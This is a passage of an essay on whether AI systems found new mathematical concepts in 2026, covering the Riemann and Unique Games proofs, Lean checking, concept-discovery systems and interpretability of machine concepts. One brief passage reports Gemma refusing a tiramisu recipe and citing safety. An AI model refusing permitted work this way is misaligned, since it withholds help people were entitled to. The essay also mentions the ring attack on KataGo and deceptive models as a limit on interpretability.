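The same release lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.3712 to 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson describes the approach as completely different from the one behind the earlier records. The 13-page proof explains why methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as we like must exist, but it doesn't produce one that anyone could run. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 products, by contrast, is a full list of instructions with no explanation of why it works.

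The proof uses a theory that Volker Strassen developed after his work on 2 × 2 matrices. Strassen considered every measure of a multiplication problem's size that behaves consistently when problems are combined or simplified. He proved that the number of products needed for very large problems depends on the largest value any of these measures gives. Bounding every measure is therefore enough to bound the exponent.

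The model did this by comparing matrices with polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes only 2a − 1 products. For a = 2, multiplying p₀ + p₁t by q₀ + q₁t needs only the three products p₀q₀, p₁q₁ and (p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁), because subtracting the first two from the third gives the middle coefficient.

In outline, each measure comes with a number t, and the exponent for matrices is at most the largest value of 3t. The efficient method for polynomials implies that a quantity P(a) is at most (2a − 1)^(1/t), and a new inequality shows that P(a) is at least a^(4/3). Both bounds can hold for large a only if 1/t is at least 4/3. So t is at most 3/4, and the exponent is at most 9/4.

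The inequality is the new part. Earlier methods broke a large problem into blocks and had to discard most of them when the blocks shared variables. The new inequality keeps all the blocks and loses a fixed factor of 5. Xie found no earlier version of the inequality, but did find an uncited 2026 paper by Alman and Li that uses a similar overall plan.

The inequality is a better candidate for a learnable concept than the 48-product method, because a specialist can read it and try it on other problems. A search like AlphaEvolve's would not have found it, since the evaluator counts the products in a finished method and an inequality has no products to count.

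Xie examined 38 of the release's 372 groups of results and found that many proofs apply an established theorem in a new setting. Some also contain a new, self-contained statement. One proof shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. An intermediate step shows that if any such colouring with k colours exists, then so does one, in a slightly weakened sense, whose colour regions have definite areas. Mathematicians had treated the existence of these two kinds of colouring as possibly different questions.

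Xie has also reused a lemma from another proof in the release, about simple logic circuits. Xie extended the original result from circuits with three layers to those with any fixed number of layers. But Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 groups.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A second result about hard problems followed within three weeks. *3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods had reduced the exponent to a smaller multiple of n, and the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was the conjecture that no method could make the exponent grow more slowly than in proportion to n.

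OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. In both refutations, the algorithm's running time is 2 raised to an exponent that shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. The Unique Games result is still meaningful, because an algorithm with such a running time can be far too slow to count as fast.

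Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This is good evidence that people could separate the main idea from the machine's first version of it, as they did with the unit distance proof. It also shows that a surprising result need not be hard to explain.

### What Lean checks

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is much like checking that a program never puts text where a number belongs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step this way, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

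The Lean kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 42% of its papers three days after the release, and that a few of the formal statements had technical faults. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative behind Lean's library Mathlib, said that some seemed to prove less than the paper claimed. OpenAI also withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign.

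The Riemann proof uses a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which avoids the problem of meaning. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 files support them.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) lists the checks that volunteers ran in the first two days. The code compiles, depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and does not contain "sorry", the keyword that lets a user skip a step. Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels accepted every file. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

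### How the Riemann proof is put together

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error at this point is less than 550, and that for larger numbers it grows at most slightly faster than their square root. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The claim is that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have real part ½.

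*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three steps. The first concerns sums over primes such as

G(x) = Σ Λ(n)(x/n − 1) − x log x + (1 + γ)x

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to x. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. For x = 10, the three parts are about 9.11, −23.03 and 15.77, so G(10) is about 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, G(x) stays within roughly 0.046√x of 1.84.

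1. **The estimate.** Combinations of such sums stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x. The proof needs this in one direction only, and only for x in certain ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as we like.
2. **The analysis.** A zero with real part greater than ½ would eventually push the sum through the ceiling, so there are none.
3. **The reflection.** A zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so every nontrivial zero lies on the line.

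The second and third steps use well-understood methods. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the estimate, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory.

The main idea behind the estimate is modeled on Sergei Stepanov's method for an analogous problem about curves over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes several times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes three times over at every solution, the equation has at most four solutions.

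We can find a polynomial's repeated roots by differentiating it, but we cannot differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested replacing repeated roots with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, so a sum up to one million needs about a thousand. Mathematicians knew theta lifts well, but using such a long chain in place of repeated roots appears to be new.

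### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge's four-page announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a shared effort. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The timeline begins on 6 October, with a version of Stepanov's argument in OpenAI's release, and ends on 16 November. Alpöge recognised what the OpenAI system's idea might be good for, and within six weeks it had led to a much larger result.

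Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Experts have started studying it, and hundreds of mathematicians came to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

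Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog. Producing a proof once required understanding it, but no longer does. The post compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in an endless library and takes it off the shelf for everyone to read. Persiflage later conceded that this comparison makes Alpöge sound too passive, and does not know how to judge the achievement.

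One commenter on the post points out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although no single person understands all of its proof. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because people wrote that proof and understood the parts they wrote.

### New mathematics or a very wide search

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador argues that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply. To measure the proof's breadth, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covers 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join different fields, both the highest figures of the five.

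Zador is not a mathematician and warns that software produced the whole map, mainly from the names of files and results. Such sorting can be rough. In the other map of the Riemann code, the classifier matches a language model's reading of a file only about half the time. The comparison also includes only one AI proof besides the Riemann proof, and that one was about fluids. It supports the claim that the Riemann proof is broad, but gives little information about how Claude found it.

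Breadth also doesn't rule out a new idea. Zador reports that in March Terence Tao expected such a problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The chain of theta lifts looks like such a connection. Deep Blue is a poor comparison for this step, because a chess program chooses among moves already defined by the rules, and nobody had listed this chain as an option.

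### Whether an unexplained construction is a concept

The Unique Games proof depends on its code, and the Riemann proof depends on its chain. Without the code, the existing theorem about the Grassmann code does not give the conjecture. By the test of reach that Cao and Yang propose, each construction brought within reach a problem that decades of effort had not. On this view, whether people understand a construction does not change what it is. Most people who use a mathematical concept rely on results they could not prove themselves.

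The Riemann construction has also worked more than once. The same method proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Volunteers also combined the proof's code with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, an old statement about the divisors of a number. This second case reuses only the theorem, because anyone who assumed the Riemann hypothesis could have derived the same inequality.

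Someone who denies that these are concepts can point to the difference between using a result and using an idea. Yuen (2026) describes this difference in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Yuen had spent years on a problem that an OpenAI model solved in the summer. Yuen wrote that checking the calculations might take an afternoon but would not show why the approach made sense or what else it could prove. The Lean proof did not help with either question.

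A construction inside a single proof may also be an accident of how the machine found that proof. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, which may eliminate the chain. Cao and Yang's other condition is that a new concept should save more than its definition adds. Nobody can estimate the saving while the only complete account of the idea is 17 million lines long.

The Unique Games construction is closer to being a concept than the Riemann one. Xie has stated in a few lines what the Unique Games code must do, and a specialist could look for other noise with the same two properties. It is a real candidate for a concept, but evidence of reuse is still missing. The Riemann idea can be described in one sentence, but people cannot yet say why a chain of that length gives the estimate, so the sentence names a concept more than it explains one. The name still refers to something,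 because something in the code makes the estimate hold.

The matter would be settled if people reused the idea, as they do the colour count in the domino puzzle. If number theorists learn to tell from a problem's form whether a chain of theta lifts will solve it, they will have the concept, and it will be fair to say that Claude found it first.

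## Whether search in a large enough space can change the frame

AlphaGo could output only legal moves, but Lean accepts any correct proof, including one that introduces new definitions. The systems that produced the 2026 proofs could therefore invent new mathematical objects to reach their goal. People disagree about whether this freedom is enough to change a frame.

| Case | What people fixed | What the system could vary | Who or what judged success | Was the idea stated and reused? |
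|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Rules and goal of Go | Legal moves | Result of the game | Players revised their judgement but have no rule for when to play it |
| Ring attack on KataGo | Rules of Go and the opponent | Legal moves | Result of the game | Yes, by a person against other Go programs |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Rules and goal of chess, and the form of a concept | Moves and network weights | Result of the game, then agreement with AlphaZero | Not stated, though grandmasters solved more new puzzles |
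| FunSearch's cap sets | Problem, skeleton and score | One function | Size of the set | People stated a symmetry and reused it for larger sets |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 products | Problem, form of the answer and score | The search program | Exact check of the products | The method is reusable, but nobody has stated an idea behind it |
| Unit distance counterexample | The question | The whole argument, for or against | Mathematicians | Yes, on the sum-product problem |
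| Unique Games proof | The conjecture | The whole proof | Lean | Stated in outline, with no known reuse |
| Riemann proof | The hypothesis and some starting ideas | The rest of the proof | Lean | Reused on related functions, but not yet explained |

The systems lower in the table had more freedom, but the results in the last column do not improve steadily with more freedom. For example, the ring attack has a better result than the Riemann proof.

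### The view that the machines only explored

Every row starts from a goal and a test that people set. Even the Unique Games Conjecture, which the model chose as a step towards something else, was already 24 years old. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, concludes that the year's AI results came from within a relatively fixed conceptual framework. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which definitions to write down, and these choices change the framework.

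Some mathematicians think that finding new concepts is the main part of their work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis writes that one of his best theorems in algebra was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a classical conjecture, and he calls the version of himself who solved it "a social parasite" of the version who wrote the definitions. The new vocabulary also found its way into a 700-page book.

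By this standard the Riemann proof is unfinished. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. This proposed definition leaves open whether the code contains an idea that people could still extract.

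*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) makes the stronger claim that current systems cannot produce new frames at all. Gangloff argues that they recombine known moves and search among candidates of a type the problem has already fixed, so more computing power would make the search more thorough but would not add a new type of candidate. Gangloff's main example is Alan Turing, who in 1936 defined a machine that imitates a human clerk following a rulebook. No search among definitions of computation could begin until someone had treated the clerk's work as something to define. Gangloff calls the claim a bet, and a single counterexample would refute it.

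### The view that all discovery is search

A definition is a finite string of symbols, so a program that listed all strings in order would eventually write down every definition anyone could write, including Turing's. People chose the program's language, but the program would still produce every definition that language can express.

People also make discoveries while working on problems they inherited. Évariste Galois wanted to know which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula with roots. To find out, he attached a group of permutations to each equation, which led to group theory. Gerhard Frey built a curve from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which led to the eventual proof. Gangloff uses both cases to illustrate what machines lack. But both men were pursuing goals set by others, so pursuing a fixed goal can force someone to invent a new concept.

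Finding such a concept can be a search problem. Suppose we want to prove that every object with property P also has property Q. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, points out that mathematicians often look for a third property R that follows from P and helps to prove Q. This turns a problem about all objects into a search for one suitable R.

An older theory goes further and treats all scientific discovery this way. According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber sees discovery as finding the shortest description that accounts for a set of observations. The paper objects that some contradictions in physics call for new axioms. The shortest description may contain new axioms, so this objection does not refute Schmidhuber, but it raises the question of how a searcher would come to try them.

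There is also some direct evidence that models leave a frame they inherit. Physics World reports that a language model proved, in less than a page, the result in an Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years. Human mathematicians had started from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability, but the model took another route. In August 2026, a Claude model made progress on a problem about the distribution of the primes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem needed "a new real idea", and he told Scientific American, in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, that the result seemed to provide one.

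### What it costs to find a colouring

The colouring of the mutilated chessboard shows why a search may not find a concept even when the space contains it. The 62 squares can be coloured black or white in 2⁶² ways, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. In only two of these, the usual colouring and its reverse, does every possible domino cover one square of each colour. A program that tested a billion random colourings per second would take about 73 years on average to find one of the two.

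The search becomes trivial once someone asks for a colouring in which neighbouring squares always differ. We colour one square black, its neighbours white, their neighbours black, and so on until all 62 squares are coloured. Nearly all the difficulty lies in thinking to ask for such a colouring, and nothing in the puzzle's rules suggests it, because they never mention colour.

The vocabulary a search uses also affects how soon it finds a concept. If the squares have row and column numbers, the colouring is a short formula: a square is black if its row and column add up to an even number. If each square has only a name, the colouring has to be written as a list of at least 30 names. Both languages can express the concept, but a search that tries short expressions first will reach it far sooner with row and column numbers. Adding a good definition to the language also makes later concepts easier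 to reach.

Existing experiments mostly test the easier half of this task. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports that several language models can abandon their default answer when the stated constraints exclude it. This is like finding the colouring after being told that neighbours must differ. The paper does not settle how a model would propose the constraints and the space of answers itself.

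These considerations weaken both views. The search view is correct that the space contains every definition, but knowing this barely helps predict what a search will find. Gangloff's argument from fixed types applies to FunSearch, whose skeleton could output only sets, but it applies poorly to proofs, which can define a new kind of object and then reason about it. For proofs, the limit is efficiency, which faster or better-guided systems can improve.

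Gowers also describes the limit as one of efficiency. Language models have broad knowledge and can make many failed attempts, but people are better at sensing which attempts to drop. Gowers often got responses from GPT-5.6 Pro claiming to have reduced a problem to a narrower question. This seemed promising until it had happened five times without progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so there are few examples from which models can learn when to drop an attempt. Gowers wrote this in August 2026, before the Unique Games and Riemann proofs, and expected the gap to close quite soon.

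Turing's case still points to a limit that a larger space does not remove. His definition can be written in Lean, but a proof checker can't be used to test the claim that it captures what a clerk does when calculating, because that claim is not a formal statement. People accepted the claim because the definition fitted their informal idea of calculation, so a system searching for such definitions would need some way to judge that fit.

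### Systems that propose conjectures and definitions

A proof can also introduce a new concept without raising a new question. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians eventually asked instead whether such a procedure could exist, and proved that it could not. An evaluator that rewarded only a working procedure would have given this proof no credit. In the unit distance case, the model supplied the new step, but people saw that the step might settle the sum-product problem.

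Several recent systems are designed to produce their own questions or definitions, and their designers have had to decide what counts as interesting. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, judged their system, FERMAT, against a textbook. FERMAT builds new definitions from old ones by fixed rules. For example, starting from "x times z equals y", it can define "x divides y" to mean that some z makes the equation true. A language model evolves the program that selects which concepts are worth developing.

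Guided by the best programs, FERMAT started from basic arithmetic and found about 24 of 180 items from an introductory number theory book, compared with about 4 when choices were random. It found the concept of a prime number but few of the book's conjectures. The test counts only items already in the book, so a new concept would score nothing.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, rewarded provability instead. They based their test on Euler's observation that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 because it has a hole. To explain the difference, mathematicians needed a new quantity, the first *Betti number*, which is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a ring-shaped surface. They arrived at it largely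 through attempts at proof.

In this system, one agent proposes formulas about a collection of surfaces, a second shifts attention to awkward examples, and a prover tests the results. When the system was rewarded for provable statements, 5.7% of its statements used the first Betti number, compared with 3.2% without that reward. Fitting formulas to the data alone never produced it in 750 statements. Rewarding provability therefore steered the system towards the concept, although nobody rewarded the concept itself. However, people had made the concept easy to reach by describing the surfaces with quantities from linear algebra, since the Betti number is the difference between two of these.

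The team also gave the data for spheres and rings to leading language models and asked for an interesting formula. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the underlying idea in 12 of 60 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. After a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one. Astra typically described the numbers correctly but did not connect them to shape. This is good evidence that a model can be skilled at solving problems without being skilled at seeing what a pattern is about. However, it comes from a single dataset, and the gap between the two models suggests that not all models share this weakness. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote on 30 November that no AI system had yet autonomously given people a new concept as clear and significant as that of a group.

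Other researchers ask judges which conjectures they prefer. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, had an agent record how each theorem in a field changes the assumptions or conclusions of earlier ones, then propose a next step. Three language models compared its conjectures with those of an agent that worked without such a record, making 90 comparisons across 30 starting papers. They preferred the guided agent's conjecture in 50 comparisons and the other agent's in 29, with 11 ties. The mathematician who wrote 12 of the papers preferred the guided agent's conjecture for 8 of them.

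The difference is no longer statistically significant if each paper counts only once. The judges also found the guided agent's conjectures less plausible, and nobody has proved any of them. The method is designed to extend known theorems, which makes it a poor way to look for a new frame. *Moonshine* (2026), another research agent, also stayed close to existing work when it derived a "Neural Jacobian Conjecture" from the classical Jacobian conjecture.

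Mathematical taste may nevertheless be easier to measure than sceptics suggest. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff tried to predict which theorems contributors to Lean's library had marked as main results. A simple model used features such as statement length and proof depth. Given one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same field, it ranked the marked one higher 78% of the time. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the prediction.

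A system could use such a score to choose among its own results. But the score is learned from what mathematicians already value, and a change of frame can alter what they value. The score also applies only to theorems that already have proofs, which excludes new definitions and open questions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI on unpublished research problems, does not propose a concrete way to measure whether a system can produce useful definitions and frameworks.

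### Stating the idea and using it elsewhere

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests valuing a concept by how much it shortens other proofs, much as Cao and Yang do. This measure is sensible for a whole library, but few of the ideas in the table have had time to shorten other proofs. Gangloff's rougher test suits single cases better. A new concept is usually short and lets people prove results they could not prove before, while a counterexample is usually long and specific to its problem.

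The best way to separate the cases is to ask whether someone can state the idea apart from the result in which it first appeared and use it to do something else. This test favours famous results, because more people try to reuse them, and it works only after the fact. But it does not depend on the size of the search space or on who set the goal.

The unit distance proof passes. Its new step, letting the degree of the number field grow, can be stated in one line, and people reused it on the sum-product problem. The proof would not win Gangloff's bet, because the bet requires a new category of object and number fields were already familiar. The ring attack also passes, though its idea is more about Go programs than about Go. Move 37 and the 48 products fail for now, because people can reuse the move and the method but cannot state a general idea behind either.

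The other four cases remain disputed. FunSearch's symmetry counts as an idea, but people stated it, so they have a strong claim to the concept. AlphaZero's examples may not share a single concept. The Unique Games code has no known reuse yet, and no one has explained the Riemann method in a way that would help people see where else to try it.

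## Whether networks hold concepts that human vocabulary misses

Nobody has put AlphaZero's chess ideas into a rule that players can use, and researchers have the same difficulty with other neural networks. Interpretability research usually describes a network using *features*, properties that it represents internally, and *circuits*, groups of connected parts that compute something from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known example in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the first feature stands for Texas.

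People gave the "Texas" feature its name. To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds each set of activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. It is trained only to rebuild the activations accurately from few directions, so a direction doesn't have to mean anything to a person. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels each direction by what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common.

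If a chess network chooses moves partly through features that have no human name, an explanation that uses only named concepts will leave out part of how it plays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, counts a coherent, reusable unit of information as a concept even if people have no natural description for it. The review adds that most research still concentrates on concepts people readily understand.

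### Kim's case for studying what only machines know

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the AlphaZero chess study, argued for studying concepts that human vocabulary misses in a 2022 talk. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim described some things that only people can represent, some that only machines can, and some that both can. She placed AlphaGo's move 37 in the machine-only group and proposed developing a language to expand the shared group. She expected this language to look unlike any human language, and thought that different tasks would need different languages.

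The argument is that researchers who look only for human concepts in a network will miss any others it contains. If the network plays or reasons better than any person, those concepts may be the reason. AlphaGo's Move 37 is a weak example of such a concept, though, because Go players already had words for it.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest using language models as teachers in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They imagine a chess tutor that works out what a player already understands, introduces an unfamiliar idea under a placeholder name such as "super_chess_37", and designs puzzles just beyond the player's reach. The player could also ask questions, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not. They admit that superhuman knowledge is hard to check and that the approach suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones.

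### Training a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts. A good word would fall between two levels of detail. A complete list of a network's activations is exact but too detailed to discuss, while the statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is easy to discuss but too general to predict its moves.

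A new word can also help people avoid seeing human concepts where there are none. In 2017 OpenAI found a single "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept. The three researchers accept that such a description may exist, but point out that people without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form the word "houseboat". A new word only makes a concept easier to refer to, though, and someone still has to find out what the word means.

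A language model starts by converting each word into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. To add a word, the researchers give it a new embedding and freeze everything else in the model. They then collect prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust the embedding until the model is more likely to produce the preferred responses. The model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

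Whether people teach the model or the model teaches people depends on who chooses the preferred responses. In two of the three experiments, people taught Gemma, a small Google model, new words for human concepts. One of these words stood for variety. Without it, Gemma almost always picked 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses found a given target only about 20% of the time. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

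Only the third experiment aimed to convey a concept from machine to human. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each instruction, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" this word, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5. The average for "extremely not" was 3.2, although the training had never included the negative. In response to one negative request, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe, citing safety.

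This shows that a trained word can combine with ordinary English, but it is weak evidence that people can learn a machine concept this way. The difference in scores is small, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4, and the comparison doesn't show how the new word differs from "good".

### A word for brevity that only machines share

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples.

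The team then asked Gemma what the new words meant. To check its answers, they replaced each new word in the prompt with Gemma's description and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. Summaries of Gemma's answers to a longer questionnaire closed 83% of the gap on average, while the synonym Gemma gave most often closed only 25%.

Gemma suggested a surprising synonym, "lack", for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of the larger model Gemini from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because, unlike people, both models treat it as a request for brevity.

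The concept is still brevity, which people already have. A better candidate for a machine concept in the same paper is the property of being more probable, according to Gemini, than a reference response. People have no direct sense of this property. Gemma produced responses with it 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67% of the time when the prompt used a word trained to mean it. A new word can therefore convey a concept that is hard to convey by example. But people had specified how to measure the concept, and the word conveyed it to another model, not to a person.

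### A chess network with hard-to-read deeper layers

Lomasov and colleagues studied a chess network with 270 million parameters that chooses moves without searching ahead. They looked for six human concepts in it, including control of the centre and knight outposts (knights supported by pawns deep in the opponent's position). They trained probes on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 to distinguish positions with each concept from those without it. One kind of probe adapted the concept vectors from the AlphaZero study.

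The probes' accuracy fell from up to 85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. If half the positions contain the concept, guessing is right 50% of the time.

The researchers also tested the probes on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, where memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The concept-vector probes, trained on standard chess, had these accuracies:

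| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The falls range from about 4 to 11 percentage points, or from about 1.5 to 12 with the other two kinds of probe included. This is less than the 10–20% in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes had learned only from standard positions, so some of the fall may reflect patterns the probes learned rather than how the network represents the concept. Training them on Chess960 alone did not help much, though 240 positions is very little data.

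The decline in the deeper layers does not necessarily mean that new concepts replaced the human ones. The network may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that linear probes miss. One of the three probes, a small neural network that could detect more complicated patterns, also became less accurate with depth. This is weak evidence against the information being stored in a hidden form, because that probe scored only 57–67% on standard chess, where concept vectors scored 77–86%. The study also tested only human concepts, so it could not show what, if anything, replaced them.

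### Evidence of convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models grow, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If people's concepts reflect the same reality, few important concepts may be unique to machines.

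We can use 1,000 captioned pictures to measure how much a vision model and a language model agree about which things are similar. For each picture, we list the 10 others that the vision model represents most similarly. We then list the 10 captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and count how many items appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of the entries, because each list contains 10 of the other 999 items.

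Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities, and their scores can rise with a model's size without any real agreement. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which increases chance similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Going from 24 to 48 layers in both models raises the number of possible pairs from 576 to 2,304, which makes a high match by chance more likely.

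In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled which items belonged together to measure how high the scores rose by chance, then corrected for that. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way this correction treats the best-matching layers can remove the convergence trend, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

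These results compare models with each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly. Language models also learn from human writing, so they would resemble people even if reality did not favour any particular set of concepts. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned something that tracks king safety without seeing a human game.

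*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar representations can still differ in content. Suppose one system has a feature that responds to horses, and another has a feature that responds to horses and to cows seen in the dark. The two features will respond the same way to nearly every picture, even though they represent different concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass human abilities. Better performance alone doesn't imply a wider gap, since a machine can win by weighing familiar concepts more accurately, as AlphaZero may do. The evidence of convergence makes a large overlap between human and machine concepts likely, but we can infer little from it about how much lies outside the overlap or how important that part is.

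### From chess to language models

Researchers can check an unfamiliar chess concept in two ways. Because every game has a clear result, they can measure whether a player that uses the concept wins more often. They can also test grandmasters before and after teaching them the concept. Neither check is generally available for a language model's concepts. Advice to a friend has no clear result that shows whether it was good, and nobody is an expert on a feature that mixes tone, topic and grammar in an unfamiliar way. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because researchers can check the output with proof checkers and software tests.

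Language models are also less likely than AlphaZero to have mostly unfamiliar concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) coins the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that have no adequate human counterpart, but it predicts that a substantial part of a language model will match human categories because the model learned from human material.

Some methods for studying chess networks also apply to language models. Researchers can contrast preferred and rejected outputs, as they did with AlphaZero's lines of play, and they can change a feature and observe how the model's behavior changes. They can also use a language model to describe its own activations in English, which they can't do with a chess network.

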